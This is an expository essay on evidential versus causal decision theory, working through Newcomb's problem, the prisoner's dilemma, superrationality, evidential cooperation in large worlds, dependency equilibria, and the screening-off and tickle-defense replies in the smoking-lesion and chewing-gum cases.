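# Evidential decision theory's case for acausal trade and the screening-off challenge

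## Evidential and causal expected utility, and deals between agents who cannot interact

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival accounts of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. Both rank acts by expected utility, and they give the same ranking for most choices. They differ when an act is evidence of something good that it does not help cause, because only EDT counts that evidence in the act's favor.

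*Acausal Trade*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, applies the term to two agents who both benefit because each does what it predicts the other would want. They may be unable to communicate or affect each other, and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Such an agent makes a real sacrifice for a partner it can never contact or affect, and whether it has a reason to do so depends largely on whether evidential or causal decision theory is correct.

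### Credence, conditional probability and utility

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The conditional probability of S given A, written P(S|A), is an agent's credence in S on the supposition that A is true. Probability theory defines it as P(S & A) divided by P(A), when P(A) is not zero.

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and both seem equally likely. Before any toss, the credence that the second toss will land heads is 3/4. Given heads on the first toss, it is 5/6. The first toss is evidence about the coin, which affects both tosses, but it has no influence on the second toss. Conditional probabilities reflect this kind of evidence just as they reflect the effect of a cause.

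Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, whatever the agent cares about. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probability to use as the weight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the difficulty with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. Suppose passing is worth 10 units to him and studying takes away 1. If he passes, he gets 9 with studying and 10 without. If he fails, he gets −1 with studying and 0 without, so in either case he is 1 unit better off not having studied.

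This is an argument from dominance. One act dominates another when it has the better outcome in every state. Here the argument is plainly bad, because studying makes passing more likely. If the student's chance of passing is 0.8 with study and 0.3 without, studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, against 0.3 × 10 = 3 for not studying. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the usual remedy, which is to require that the states in a decision table be independent of the acts. Independence can mean either that the acts do not cause the states or that they are not evidence about them, and evidential and causal decision theory disagree about which kind a dominance argument needs.

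### The two formulas

Let u(A,S) be the utility of doing A when the state is S. The evidential expected utility of A is

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) · u(A,S)

where the sum runs over all the states. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this measure in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* under the name "desirability". As Jeffrey, in the later chapter *Decision*, points out, it ranks more than acts: a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing full well that the weather is out of reach. V(A) is in effect a measure of how welcome the news of A would be. An agent who follows EDT does whatever it would be most glad to learn that it had done.

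The formula requires the agent to have credences about its own acts. Some decision theorists doubt that an agent can sensibly have such credences while still deciding. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, notes this debate and assumes that an agent can. The evidential case for acausal deals needs the same assumption.

CDT replaces the conditional credence with an unconditional one:

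U(A) = Σ P(S) · u(A,S)

This is correct only if the act has no causal influence on the states S, so the student's states cannot be "he passes" and "he fails". The philosopher David Lewis used states he called dependency hypotheses. Each specifies completely how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. Three are enough for the exam. Suppose the student has credence 0.5 that he passes if and only if he studies, 0.3 that he passes either way, and 0.2 that he fails either way. Then U(study) = 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and U(not study) = 0.3 × 10 = 3.

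These figures match those from the conditional probabilities. The theories agree about the exam because studying is evidence of passing only insofar as it helps to cause passing. One of CDT's other formulations uses the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain" and needs no dependency hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formulations of CDT make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

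### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of conflict is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The agent knows all this.

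| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is proportional to money. Huttegger works out the evidential values:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

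An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box. For CDT, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Since the predictor has already acted, p is the same for both choices:

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. A follower of CDT can accept that one-boxers tend to find the million and two-boxers tend to find nothing, but CDT's expected utility calculation doesn't include that correlation.

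The conflict can arise even if the predictor is often wrong. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, averaged the agent's credence that the prediction is right given one-boxing and the agent's credence that it is right given two-boxing. With these sums of money, EDT favors one-boxing whenever that average exceeds 0.5005, even if one of the two credences is very low. For example, if the predictor correctly identifies 99% of two-boxers but only 10% of one-boxers, one-boxing still has the higher evidential value, at 100,000 against 11,000.

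*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% endorsed taking both boxes and 20% endorsed taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to endorse taking both. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Two-boxers answer that the setup rewards irrationality, and that anyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

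### The prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's predictor is artificial, but another person can play the same role. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and each must decide whether to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve intermediate sentences, and if neither does, both serve short ones. Confessing dominates because it shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does. Yet if both prisoners reason this way, they serve longer sentences than if both keep silent. In the one-shot version, neither has a later round in which to reward or punish the other.

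Lewis held that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. He changed the payoffs to make the match exact. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. For each prisoner, the other's choice takes the place of the prediction. Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem doesn't require an advance forecast, only that the million depend on some process that is informative about the agent's choice and that the agent cannot affect. Putting a replica of the agent in the same predicament would be such a process, and the most readily available replica, though usually a poor one, is another person in that predicament.

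*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reports an objection to this identification from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. He argues that a player in a prisoner's dilemma by definition does not know what the other chooses, which contradicts the probabilistic link between act and prediction that Newcomb's problem requires. This reading of "knowledge" seems too broad, since a prisoner can be ignorant of the other's choice and still think the other is more likely to keep silent if she herself does. Her problem is the same even if a dilemma with that feature should be called something else. Lewis agreed that when the feature is missing, because the two prisoners are too unlike or both choose at random, both theories favor taking the $1,000.

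### A deal with a partner out of reach

An acausal deal is an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot communicate with each other or observe or affect each other's choices. An agent complies if it does its part and refuses if it does not. A simple example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. An Alignment Forum post also called *Acausal Trade* distinguishes a copy in the next room, with whom the agent will interact after both have chosen, from a copy in the next universe, with whom it never will.

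Agents who cannot interact could still have something to exchange. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can produce 1 more unit of value by her own standards, or 100 units for distant agents who also value things such as art and science. A distant art lover may already have plenty of art around her, but also a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. Both would be far better off if each served the other's values. But *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) observes that agents in separate universes can neither talk nor enforce an agreement, which leaves them in a collective prisoner's dilemma.

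In a smaller deal, which is easier to calculate with, an agent who complies loses 1 unit and its partner gains 10. The partner faces the same terms. Each cell of the table gives the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner complies | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 9, 9 | −1, 10 |
| Agent refuses | 10, 0 − 1 = −1 | 0, 0 |

If the partner complies, the agent gets 10 by refusing and 9 by complying. If the partner refuses, the agent gets 0 by refusing and −1 by complying. Refusing therefore dominates, since it yields 1 more whatever the partner does. But if both refuse, each gets 0 instead of the 9 each would get if both complied. Jeffrey uses the same structure for a dilemma between two prisoners who think alike. His utilities of 0, 1, 10 and 11 are these payoffs with 1 added to each, which does not change any choice.

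The same pattern holds with more players. Oesterheld describes a game, adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people each submit one letter, C or D, without consulting one another. Choosing C gives every other player $2, and choosing D gives the sender $5. If k other players choose C, a player receives 2k dollars for choosing C and 2k + 5 dollars for choosing D, so D dominates. Yet each player gets $38 if everyone chooses C, compared with $5 if everyone chooses D.

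In the two-party deal, the agent's own payoffs are the same as the student's in the exam: 9, −1, 10 and 0. Dominance misled the student, so we can't conclude from the payoff table alone that refusing is right. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, makes this point with an actor who tries to copy whichever button a prisoner pushes and occasionally fails. The prisoner earns a thousand minutes of freedom if both push CONFESS and a million if both push DON'T. In a four-cell payoff table, CONFESS looks better whatever the actor does, but a prisoner who follows the table will almost certainly lose the million. Leslie thinks it is equally wrong to rely on the table against a faithful replica, whose choice matches the prisoner's but isn't caused by it.

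Defenders of CDT reject that last step. The actor's choice is an effect of the prisoner's, so it was never a proper state for a causal calculation. The distant partner's choice is not an effect of the agent's. Let q be the agent's credence that the partner complies:

U(comply) = 9q − (1 − q) = 10q − 1

U(refuse) = 10q

Refusing is better by exactly 1 for every value of q, so an agent who follows CDT refuses. This result follows from the expected utility calculation alone, without assuming a dominance principle. That helps defenders of CDT because Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* offers counterexamples to the causal dominance principle, though it defends two-boxing on other grounds. Resemblance between the partners does not change the result. Lewis thought it rational to take the $1,000 however alike two prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike.

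Instead of a single q, EDT uses two credences that the partner will comply, one given that the agent complies and one given that the agent refuses. These may differ greatly if the partner reasons much as the agent does. Lewis later dismissed choosing on this basis as "an irrational policy of managing the news". The open questions are whether an agent's compliance is evidence that a partner it cannot reach will comply and, if so, whether the agent should act on that evidence.

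## The evidential argument for keeping an acausal deal

Evidential decision theory recommends complying with an acausal deal only when the agent's compliance is strong enough evidence that the partner complies too. The argument has four premises.

1. The partner faces a choice that matches the agent's: each can give up 1 unit to bring the other 10.
2. By the agent's own credences at the moment of choice, the partner is more likely to comply if the agent complies than if the agent refuses.
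3. The agent values what the partner would do by complying.
4. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest evidential expected utility, V.

If the difference in premise 2 is large enough, the agent should comply. Defenders of CDT can accept the first three premises, but they reject the fourth.

Two choices count as matching when the same kinds of reasons bear on both. Oesterheld imagines a player, Dennis, who hopes to exploit his likeness to the other players by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Players who think as he does have no interest in favoring Dennis, and a player named Dana would make the exception for Dana instead. His adopting the rule is therefore evidence that everyone exempts themselves, which is bad news for him. For the same reason, someone who complies because of the evidential argument learns little about partners who have never thought of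 it or who dismiss it.

Premise 2 is about credences, and frequencies can be a poor guide to them. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents made the same choice every time, the record would show no correlation, because neither agent's choice varied. An observer who did not yet know what such agents choose could still learn about one agent's choice from the other's. The agent is in the same position, since it does not yet know what it will choose.

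The credences also have to be those the agent holds when it chooses. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal worker who predicts almost perfectly how people play a game of this kind and tells each player what the others will do. A player who has heard the forecast learns almost nothing more about the others from her own choice, so she has no evidential reason left to cooperate. Since every player hears a forecast, nearly all of them defect, and they end up poorer than if the postal worker had said nothing.

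### How strong the evidence must be

Let r be the agent's credence that the partner complies given that the agent complies, and s the credence that the partner complies given that the agent refuses. The difference r − s is the evidential gap. With the payoffs of the running deal,

V(comply) = 9r − (1 − r) = 10r − 1

V(refuse) = 10s + 0(1 − s) = 10s

Complying has the higher value when 10r − 1 > 10s, that is, when r − s > 1/10. The difference r − s has to exceed the agent's loss from complying divided by the other side's gain. If the agent's act is no evidence about the partner's, r and s are equal and refusing is better by 1, as in the causal calculation.

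Only the gap between r and s matters here. Complying can be the better choice even if the partner will probably refuse. For example, if r is 0.3 and s is 0.1, complying is worth 2 and refusing is worth 1.

The condition is easier to understand in terms of the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent. If this probability is m whichever act the agent chooses, then r = m and s = 1 − m. The gap r − s is therefore 2m − 1, which exceeds 1/10 when m is above 0.55. If the probability depends on the agent's act, the average of its two values must exceed 0.55.

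An agent can be confident that it and its partner will make the same choice and still have no evidential reason to comply. It might be 99% sure that it will comply and 99% sure, on unrelated grounds, that the partner will. It is then about 98% sure that their choices will match, but its credence in the partner's compliance would still be 99% if it refused. Because its own choice doesn't change that credence, EDT favors refusing.

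For a prisoner's dilemma in general, let each player get a if both comply and d if both refuse. A player who complies alone gets b and one who refuses alone gets c, where c > a > d > b. Then

V(comply) = ra + (1 − r)b

V(refuse) = sc + (1 − s)d

and complying is better when r(a − b) − s(c − d) > d − b. If the chance m of a match is the same for both acts, this becomes

m > (c − b) / [(a − d) + (c − b)]

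The table applies the formula to four sets of payoffs. The second is Lewis's dilemma with the thousand and the million.

| Refuse alone, both comply, both refuse, comply alone | Chance of a match must exceed | Gap must then exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0, −1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.714 | 0.429 |

In the first three games, complying lowers the agent's payoff by a fixed amount and raises the partner's by a fixed amount, whatever the partner does. In the fourth, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, complying lowers the agent's payoff by 2 if the partner complies but only by 1 if the partner refuses, so the agent needs to know more than the gap.

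An online appendix, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, works this out. Alice gives probability α to the hypothesis that Bob's choice is bound to match hers. If it is not, she thinks he cooperates with probability Γ whatever she does. The gap between the probability that Bob cooperates if she cooperates and the probability that he does if she defects is then α. When the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, Alice should cooperate if α exceeds 1/3, whatever the value of Γ. When they are 5, 3, 1 and 0, α has to exceed (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3), which rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as Γ goes from 0 to 1, so she needs a higher α if she thinks an unconnected Bob is more likely to cooperate.

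### From the mirror principle to superrationality

Versions of the argument are older than the term "acausal trade". In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), the political scientist Steven Brams described the prisoner's dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem. He took the assumption that someone can predict the player's choice and applied it to both prisoners, with one as leader and the other as follower.

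In 1977, Lawrence Davis used what later writers call the mirror principle to argue for cooperation. The principle holds that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Two prisoners who accept it can rule out the outcomes in which only one of them confesses. Since both prefer joint silence to joint confession, it is rational for each to keep silent. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, accepts the conclusion but objects that two prisoners who both confess also obey the mirror principle, so the principle alone cannot show that silence is rational.

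Lewis's 1979 paper worked out how reliable the evidence must be in a prisoner's dilemma, though it rejected the evidential argument's conclusion. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, objects to Lewis's claim that such dilemmas are common in real life. Trade disputes and arms races are repeated games, often with the same partner, and always defecting does badly in them. The objection is fair for arms races but doesn't apply to an acausal deal, which has no later round.

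*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) reprints a June 1983 magazine column about a dilemma Hofstadter had put to twenty friends. Each was to send him one choice, C or D, which would count against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, both players would get $3 if both chose C and $1 if both chose D. If they chose differently, the one who chose D would get $5 and the other nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 in total if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D, but someone who was the only one to choose D would get $95. He told his friends not to consult anyone and to try only to make as much money as possible for themselves.

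Hofstadter thought the answer was C. If reasoning settles the question, it gives everyone the same answer, as it does when two schoolchildren in different counties divide 507 by 13. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her opinion of what the other child wrote without changing what the other child wrote. A player who sees that all rational players will send the same letter only has to compare the $57 each gets if everyone sends C with the $19 each gets if everyone sends D. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and take into account that the others do too.

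Hofstadter had expected most of his friends to cooperate. Instead, fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. At least three of the six had reasons other than Hofstadter's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 from cooperating than $10 from defecting. Another friend didn't want to appear in print as a defector, and a third flipped a coin. Sidney Nagel, who defected, gave the causal argument that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed.

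Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that the others were thinking the same way he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven players would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting against that number paid about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. He had used his own thinking as evidence about the others, but he then held the number of cooperators fixed, so he did not treat his final choice as evidence too. Defecting pays more for any fixed number. Hofstadter objected that the others could be expected to make the same last move.

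His argument has a weakness similar to the one Spohn finds in the mirror principle. A defender of CDT can agree that all rational players send the same letter and hold that the letter is D. If she sent C herself, that would suggest to her that she had made a mistake, and it need not raise her credence that nineteen rational people had sent C. Her choice is evidence about theirs only if she is unsure what reason requires or thinks the others would make the same mistakes. Oesterheld uses "superrationality" for both kinds of case but prefers to argue from similar ways of deciding, since two similar reasoners will tend to agree whether or not they reason well.

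### The donation game and evidential cooperation in large worlds

The condition is easy to state in Oesterheld's donation game, where each of 20 players chooses between giving every other player $2 (C) and taking $5 for themselves. Let N be the number of other players who choose C.

V(C) = 2 × E[N given C]

V(D) = 5 + 2 × E[N given D]

E stands for the expected number. Choosing C is better if it raises that number by more than 2.5. If the gap g is the same for each of the 19 others, the expected number rises by 19g, so C is better when 38g > 5, or g > 5/38 (about 0.13). This corresponds to a chance of about 0.57 that any given player makes the same choice.

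The gap can differ between players. Three players who are certain to choose as the agent does are enough to favor C, even if the other sixteen choose independently, because the three add $6 and the agent gives up only $5 by choosing C. A very large number of weakly correlated players could also be enough.

In some games, the answer is a shared policy of randomizing rather than "all choose C", so the players' acts can differ. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people may each send a telegram, and a sender wins a billion dollars only if nobody else sends one. No one wins if all of them send or none of them does. His solution is for each to send with probability 1/20. Someone then wins about 38% of the time, and each player's chance is a little under 2%.

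Leslie extended the idea from nearby players to very distant ones. He imagined having a double in the other half of the universe and being certain that the double would throw a stone whenever he did. If he wanted a bird killed there, he would need only to throw a stone here. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causing". He did not think it was true causation, but he thought it was just as good for making sure that something happens.

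Doubles have little to gain from trade if they want the same things and already have them. Oesterheld's 2017 proposal concerns agents who reason alike but value different things, like his suffering reducer and art lover. He argued that the universe is probably large enough to contain many such agents, which puts them in much the same position as the players of the donation game. An agent that serves the others' values gains evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are serving its own. Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now usually known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

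A simplified calculation shows roughly what ECL would require. Suppose that n agents are certain to choose alike. Each can produce u units for its own values, or v units for each of k members of the group picked at random. If all of them serve themselves, each gets u. If all of them help, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from each of the n helpers, so it expects n × (k/n) × v = kv. Helping is better when kv > u, so on these assumptions an agent should give its own values no priority over those of the others. If k is 1, for example, it should give up 2 units for its own values to produce 3 for a stranger's.

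Oesterheld admits that the perfect symmetry in this example is unrealistic. He also concludes that in ECL, unlike in ordinary trade, the agents one helps need not be those who help in return. An agent may have reason to help someone who can do nothing for it, because its choice is also evidence about whether agents who can help it will do so. But the agent must care about what happens in distant places, as premise 3 requires, because someone who cares only about how her own life goes gets nothing from good deeds in another galaxy.

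### Correlation, kindness and reciprocity

Correlation is one reason to comply in a one-shot dilemma, and it is easy to confuse with two others. An agent may comply out of kindness, because it cares how its partner fares. Or it may comply to reciprocate, because it thinks the partner's choice depends on a prediction of the agent's choice.

Kindness has nothing to do with evidence and can move a follower of CDT. If the agent values each unit the partner gets at w units of its own, complying costs 1 and brings 10w, so a value of w above 0.1 is enough. Correlation can make up for a shortfall in kindness. With an evidential gap of g, the advantage of complying over refusing is

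−1 + 10w + g(10 − w)

The last term is the extra chance that the partner complies, multiplied by the value of that compliance to the agent. This value is the 10 units the agent gains, minus the 1 unit the partner loses weighted by how much the agent cares about the partner. If w is 0.05 and g is 0.06, neither reason alone is enough to favor complying, but together they give it an advantage of about 0.1 units.

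A reciprocating partner follows a policy such as "comply only if I predict that the other side will comply". It can be very different from the agent, as long as it understands the agent well. If its predictions are right with probability h whichever act the agent chooses, the gap is 2h − 1, and complying is worthwhile when h is above 0.55. If the partner has only a 50% chance of following such a policy and otherwise ignores its prediction, the gap is halved and h has to exceed 0.6.

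EDT's calculation is the same whether the gap comes from likeness or from prediction. But a partner who merely thinks like the agent need never have considered that the agent exists, while a partner who reciprocates a predicted choice needs a good model of the agent, which is hard to get without contact, and a reason to act on it. CDT treats a prediction that has already been made as a fixed fact, unless the partner predicts by running a simulation and the agent thinks it may be inside that simulation.

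### Dependency equilibria

The argument so far has mostly relied on partners who face the same choice. In an example from Oesterheld, three players who reason alike can send one another pieces of cake, and it is hard to say what the matching choice would be.

| | Starts with | Taste | Could end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | Likes vanilla twice as much | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla |
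| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | Likes strawberry four times as much | 1 strawberry |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | Likes both equally | 2 vanilla |

All three players prefer the last column to what they started with, but many other divisions would also leave all three better off. If player 1 sends player 2 half a strawberry cake, it is unclear what she should conclude about the vanilla cake that player 2 sends her.

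Spohn's dependency equilibrium does not require matching acts. A joint probability distribution over the players' acts is a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability has the highest conditional expected utility available to the player who does it. In EDT's terms, all the players maximize V relative to the same beliefs.

The running deal has the following dependency equilibrium.

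| | Partner complies | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Agent refuses | 0.225 | 0.275 |

The partner complies with probability 0.275/0.5 = 0.55 given that the agent complies, and 0.45 given that the agent refuses. The gap is exactly 1/10, so V is 4.5 for both acts. The partner's figures are the same, so neither act is better for either player, and each player can give positive probability to both.

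If the gap were any larger, complying would be strictly better and refusing would need to have probability zero. Probabilities conditional on refusing would then be undefined, since they require dividing by zero. Spohn handles this by treating such a distribution as the limit of others in which every combination has positive probability. For mutual compliance, these distributions can assign a small probability ε to both refusing, ε² to each of the mixed outcomes, and the rest to both complying. As ε shrinks to zero, the partner's probability of complying approaches 1 given that the agent complies and 0 given that it refuses. V approaches 9 for complying and 0 for refusing, so certain mutual compliance is a dependency equilibrium.

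The same construction works for any prisoner's dilemma, because both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025) state this as a general result in *Elliptic curves in game theory* and add that infinitely many dependency equilibria leave both players better off than joint defection.

The more familiar equilibrium concepts of game theory rule out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, and mutual defection is the only such equilibrium. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows the players' acts to depend on each other. A chance device picks a combination of acts, each player learns only their own part, and no player can gain by departing from it. But a prisoner whose part is to cooperate always gains by defecting, so mutual defection is again the only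 equilibrium. Both concepts evaluate a change of act while holding fixed what the player believes about the other player. A dependency equilibrium lets that belief vary with the act.

Players who maximize V won't necessarily cooperate. Mutual refusal is also a dependency equilibrium of the running deal, as Spohn notes is true of every Nash equilibrium of a two-person game. If each player thinks the other will almost certainly refuse whatever happens, refusing maximizes V for both. The concept of dependency equilibrium shows that mutual compliance is consistent with evidential reasoning on both sides, but not whether the players have the beliefs that would support it.

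Treutlein extends dependency equilibria to ECL. In his model, agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances and can divide their resources in any proportion, so partners may have quite different things to offer. Suppose a person who wants to reduce suffering can create art worth 10 to a distant art lover by giving up 1 unit of value herself. The art lover can relieve suffering by giving up 2, and this relief is worth 8 to the first person. If both believe that they will either both do their part or both decline, the first person expects a net gain of 7 if she does her part and the art lover expects a net gain of 8, while each expects 0 from declining.

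Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium of his model is a dependency equilibrium, so evidential reasoners could sustain any such compromise. But the theory does little to pick one out, and agents who cannot talk might settle on different ones. Treutlein suggests that they could converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. He warns that this outcome is sometimes unstable because a subgroup could do better by itself.

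Spohn set the idea aside for more than twenty years because it looked like causal nonsense. If Ann's choice depends on Bob's and Bob's depends on Ann's, each seems to influence the other. In his 2007 paper, *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn appealed to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two events that do not influence each other may point to a common cause. An agent's choice arises from her beliefs, desires and intentions. If something in the past shaped these in both players, it could explain the correlation between their choices without either choice influencing the other. A later paper of the same title, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, keeps the players' choices causally independent and allows only their beliefs to be "entangled".

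## Screening off, and the tickle defense in the medical cases

If a common cause explains why two partners tend to choose alike, as Spohn suggested, the agent's choice is evidence about the partner's only because it is evidence about that cause. An agent who already knows enough about the cause may learn nothing more from its own choice. Defenders of EDT have used this point to answer some awkward medical examples, but it also threatens the evidential case for acausal deals.

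### What screening off is

A fact T screens off an act A from a state S when

P(S|A,T) = P(S|T)

If an agent knows T, learning that it has done A does not change the probability of S. In the case of the coin that may be fair or two-headed, someone who knows the coin is fair has a credence of 1/2 in heads on the second toss, whatever the result of the first. The coin's type therefore screens off one toss from the other.

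If the agent has two options and could still take either, the equation holds for both or for neither. In an acausal deal, where S is the partner's compliance, r and s are therefore equal once the agent knows T. The evidential gap is then zero, so EDT favors refusing.

With arrows running from causes to effects, the typical case looks like this:

act ← common cause → state

The act and the state have no influence on each other. They are correlated only because both depend on the common cause, so the correlation disappears for an agent who knows whether the cause is present. It also disappears for an agent who knows about the right intermediate step:

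act ← urge ← common cause → state

Even if the urge leaves the agent unsure whether the cause is present, it screens off the act from the cause, provided that the cause influences the act only through the urge.

### The smoking lesion and the chewing gum

Suppose smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. A woman who enjoys smoking is deciding whether to give it up. Say that staying free of cancer is worth 10 units to her and smoking is worth 1.

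| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 9 | −1 |
| Smokes | 10 | 0 |

These are the agent's own payoffs in the running deal, with good health in place of the partner's compliance. Under EDT, she should therefore abstain if her credence that she will stay healthy is more than 0.1 higher given that she abstains than given that she smokes. That condition holds if she takes her credences from the statistics and the lesion is common and dangerous enough. But abstaining can't remove a lesion, so she would be giving up something she enjoys only to gain evidence that she will stay healthy. Critics of EDT consider this a clear counterexample, and the reasoning they object to is also EDT's reason for complying with the deal.

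In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes an older version by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Uncharismatic rulers often do such things, and their subjects often overthrow them. But the rulers' sneaky and ignoble bearing provokes the revolts, not the acts themselves, so Solomon gains no security by restraining himself.

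Smoking really does cause cancer, which makes it hard to reason about a case in which it doesn't. Yudkowsky replaced it with chewing gum for this reason. In his story, a study finds that people who chew gum are much more likely than others to die of throat abscesses before the age of 50. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and reports these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew |
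|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows, because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria that cause abscesses. Chewers die more often only because carriers of the gene are both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew.

The totals usually quoted with this table are that 90% of chewers die and 10% of other people do. These can't be right. The death rate among all chewers is an average of 89% and 8%, so it can't be above 89%, and the rate among abstainers can't be below 11%. Consistent totals require some assumption about how common the gene is. Suppose that half the population has it, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of other people chew. Then 90% of chewers have the gene, compared with 10% of abstainers, and

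P(death|chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 ≈ 0.81

P(death|abstain) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.20

Chewing is associated with a much higher death rate overall but a lower one in each group. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

An agent who adopts these two figures as its conditional credences and follows EDT will give up gum. CDT keeps the credence in the gene at 0.5 for both acts, which makes the risk 48.5% with chewing and 55% without, so it recommends chewing. That seems sensible, even though, as Yudkowsky observes, a friend would be alarmed to hear that someone had decided to chew.

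### The tickle defense

The usual reply is that the agent already has the bad news before it decides. A gene would most naturally influence people's choices through what they feel like doing. Someone who notices an urge to chew can take account of it at once, and the decision to chew then gives no further evidence about the gene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is called the tickle defense because an introspected condition, the "tickle", screens off the choice from the gene. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote in 1980 that he had heard the defense independently from four colleagues, including Jeffrey and Lewis. He thought it could be "pushed very far, but not, I think, far enough".

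To see how it works, suppose that the gene affects chewing only by producing an urge. 90% of carriers and 10% of other people have the urge, and everyone in the study simply acted on it, chewing if they had it and abstaining if they didn't. This gives the same totals as before. Now consider a woman who has read both studies and notices the urge in herself. Her credence that she has the gene is already 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 whether she chews or not, since the gene has no further influence on what she does. So

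P(death|chew, urge) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 ≈ 0.81

P(death|abstain, urge) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.11 ≈ 0.90

EDT now tells her to chew. It gives the same advice to someone who notices that the urge is missing.

| What the agent knows | Risk if it chews | Risk if it abstains | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the population totals | 81% | 20% | Abstaining |
| It has the urge | 81% | 90% | Chewing |
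| It lacks the urge | 16% | 20% | Chewing |

The screening doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a man's introspection is hazy, and he would give the gene a credence of 0.5 if he abstained and a slightly higher one if he chewed. Chewing is still the better choice under EDT if the difference is less than about 0.08. With a larger difference, the bad news about the gene outweighs the gum's protection.

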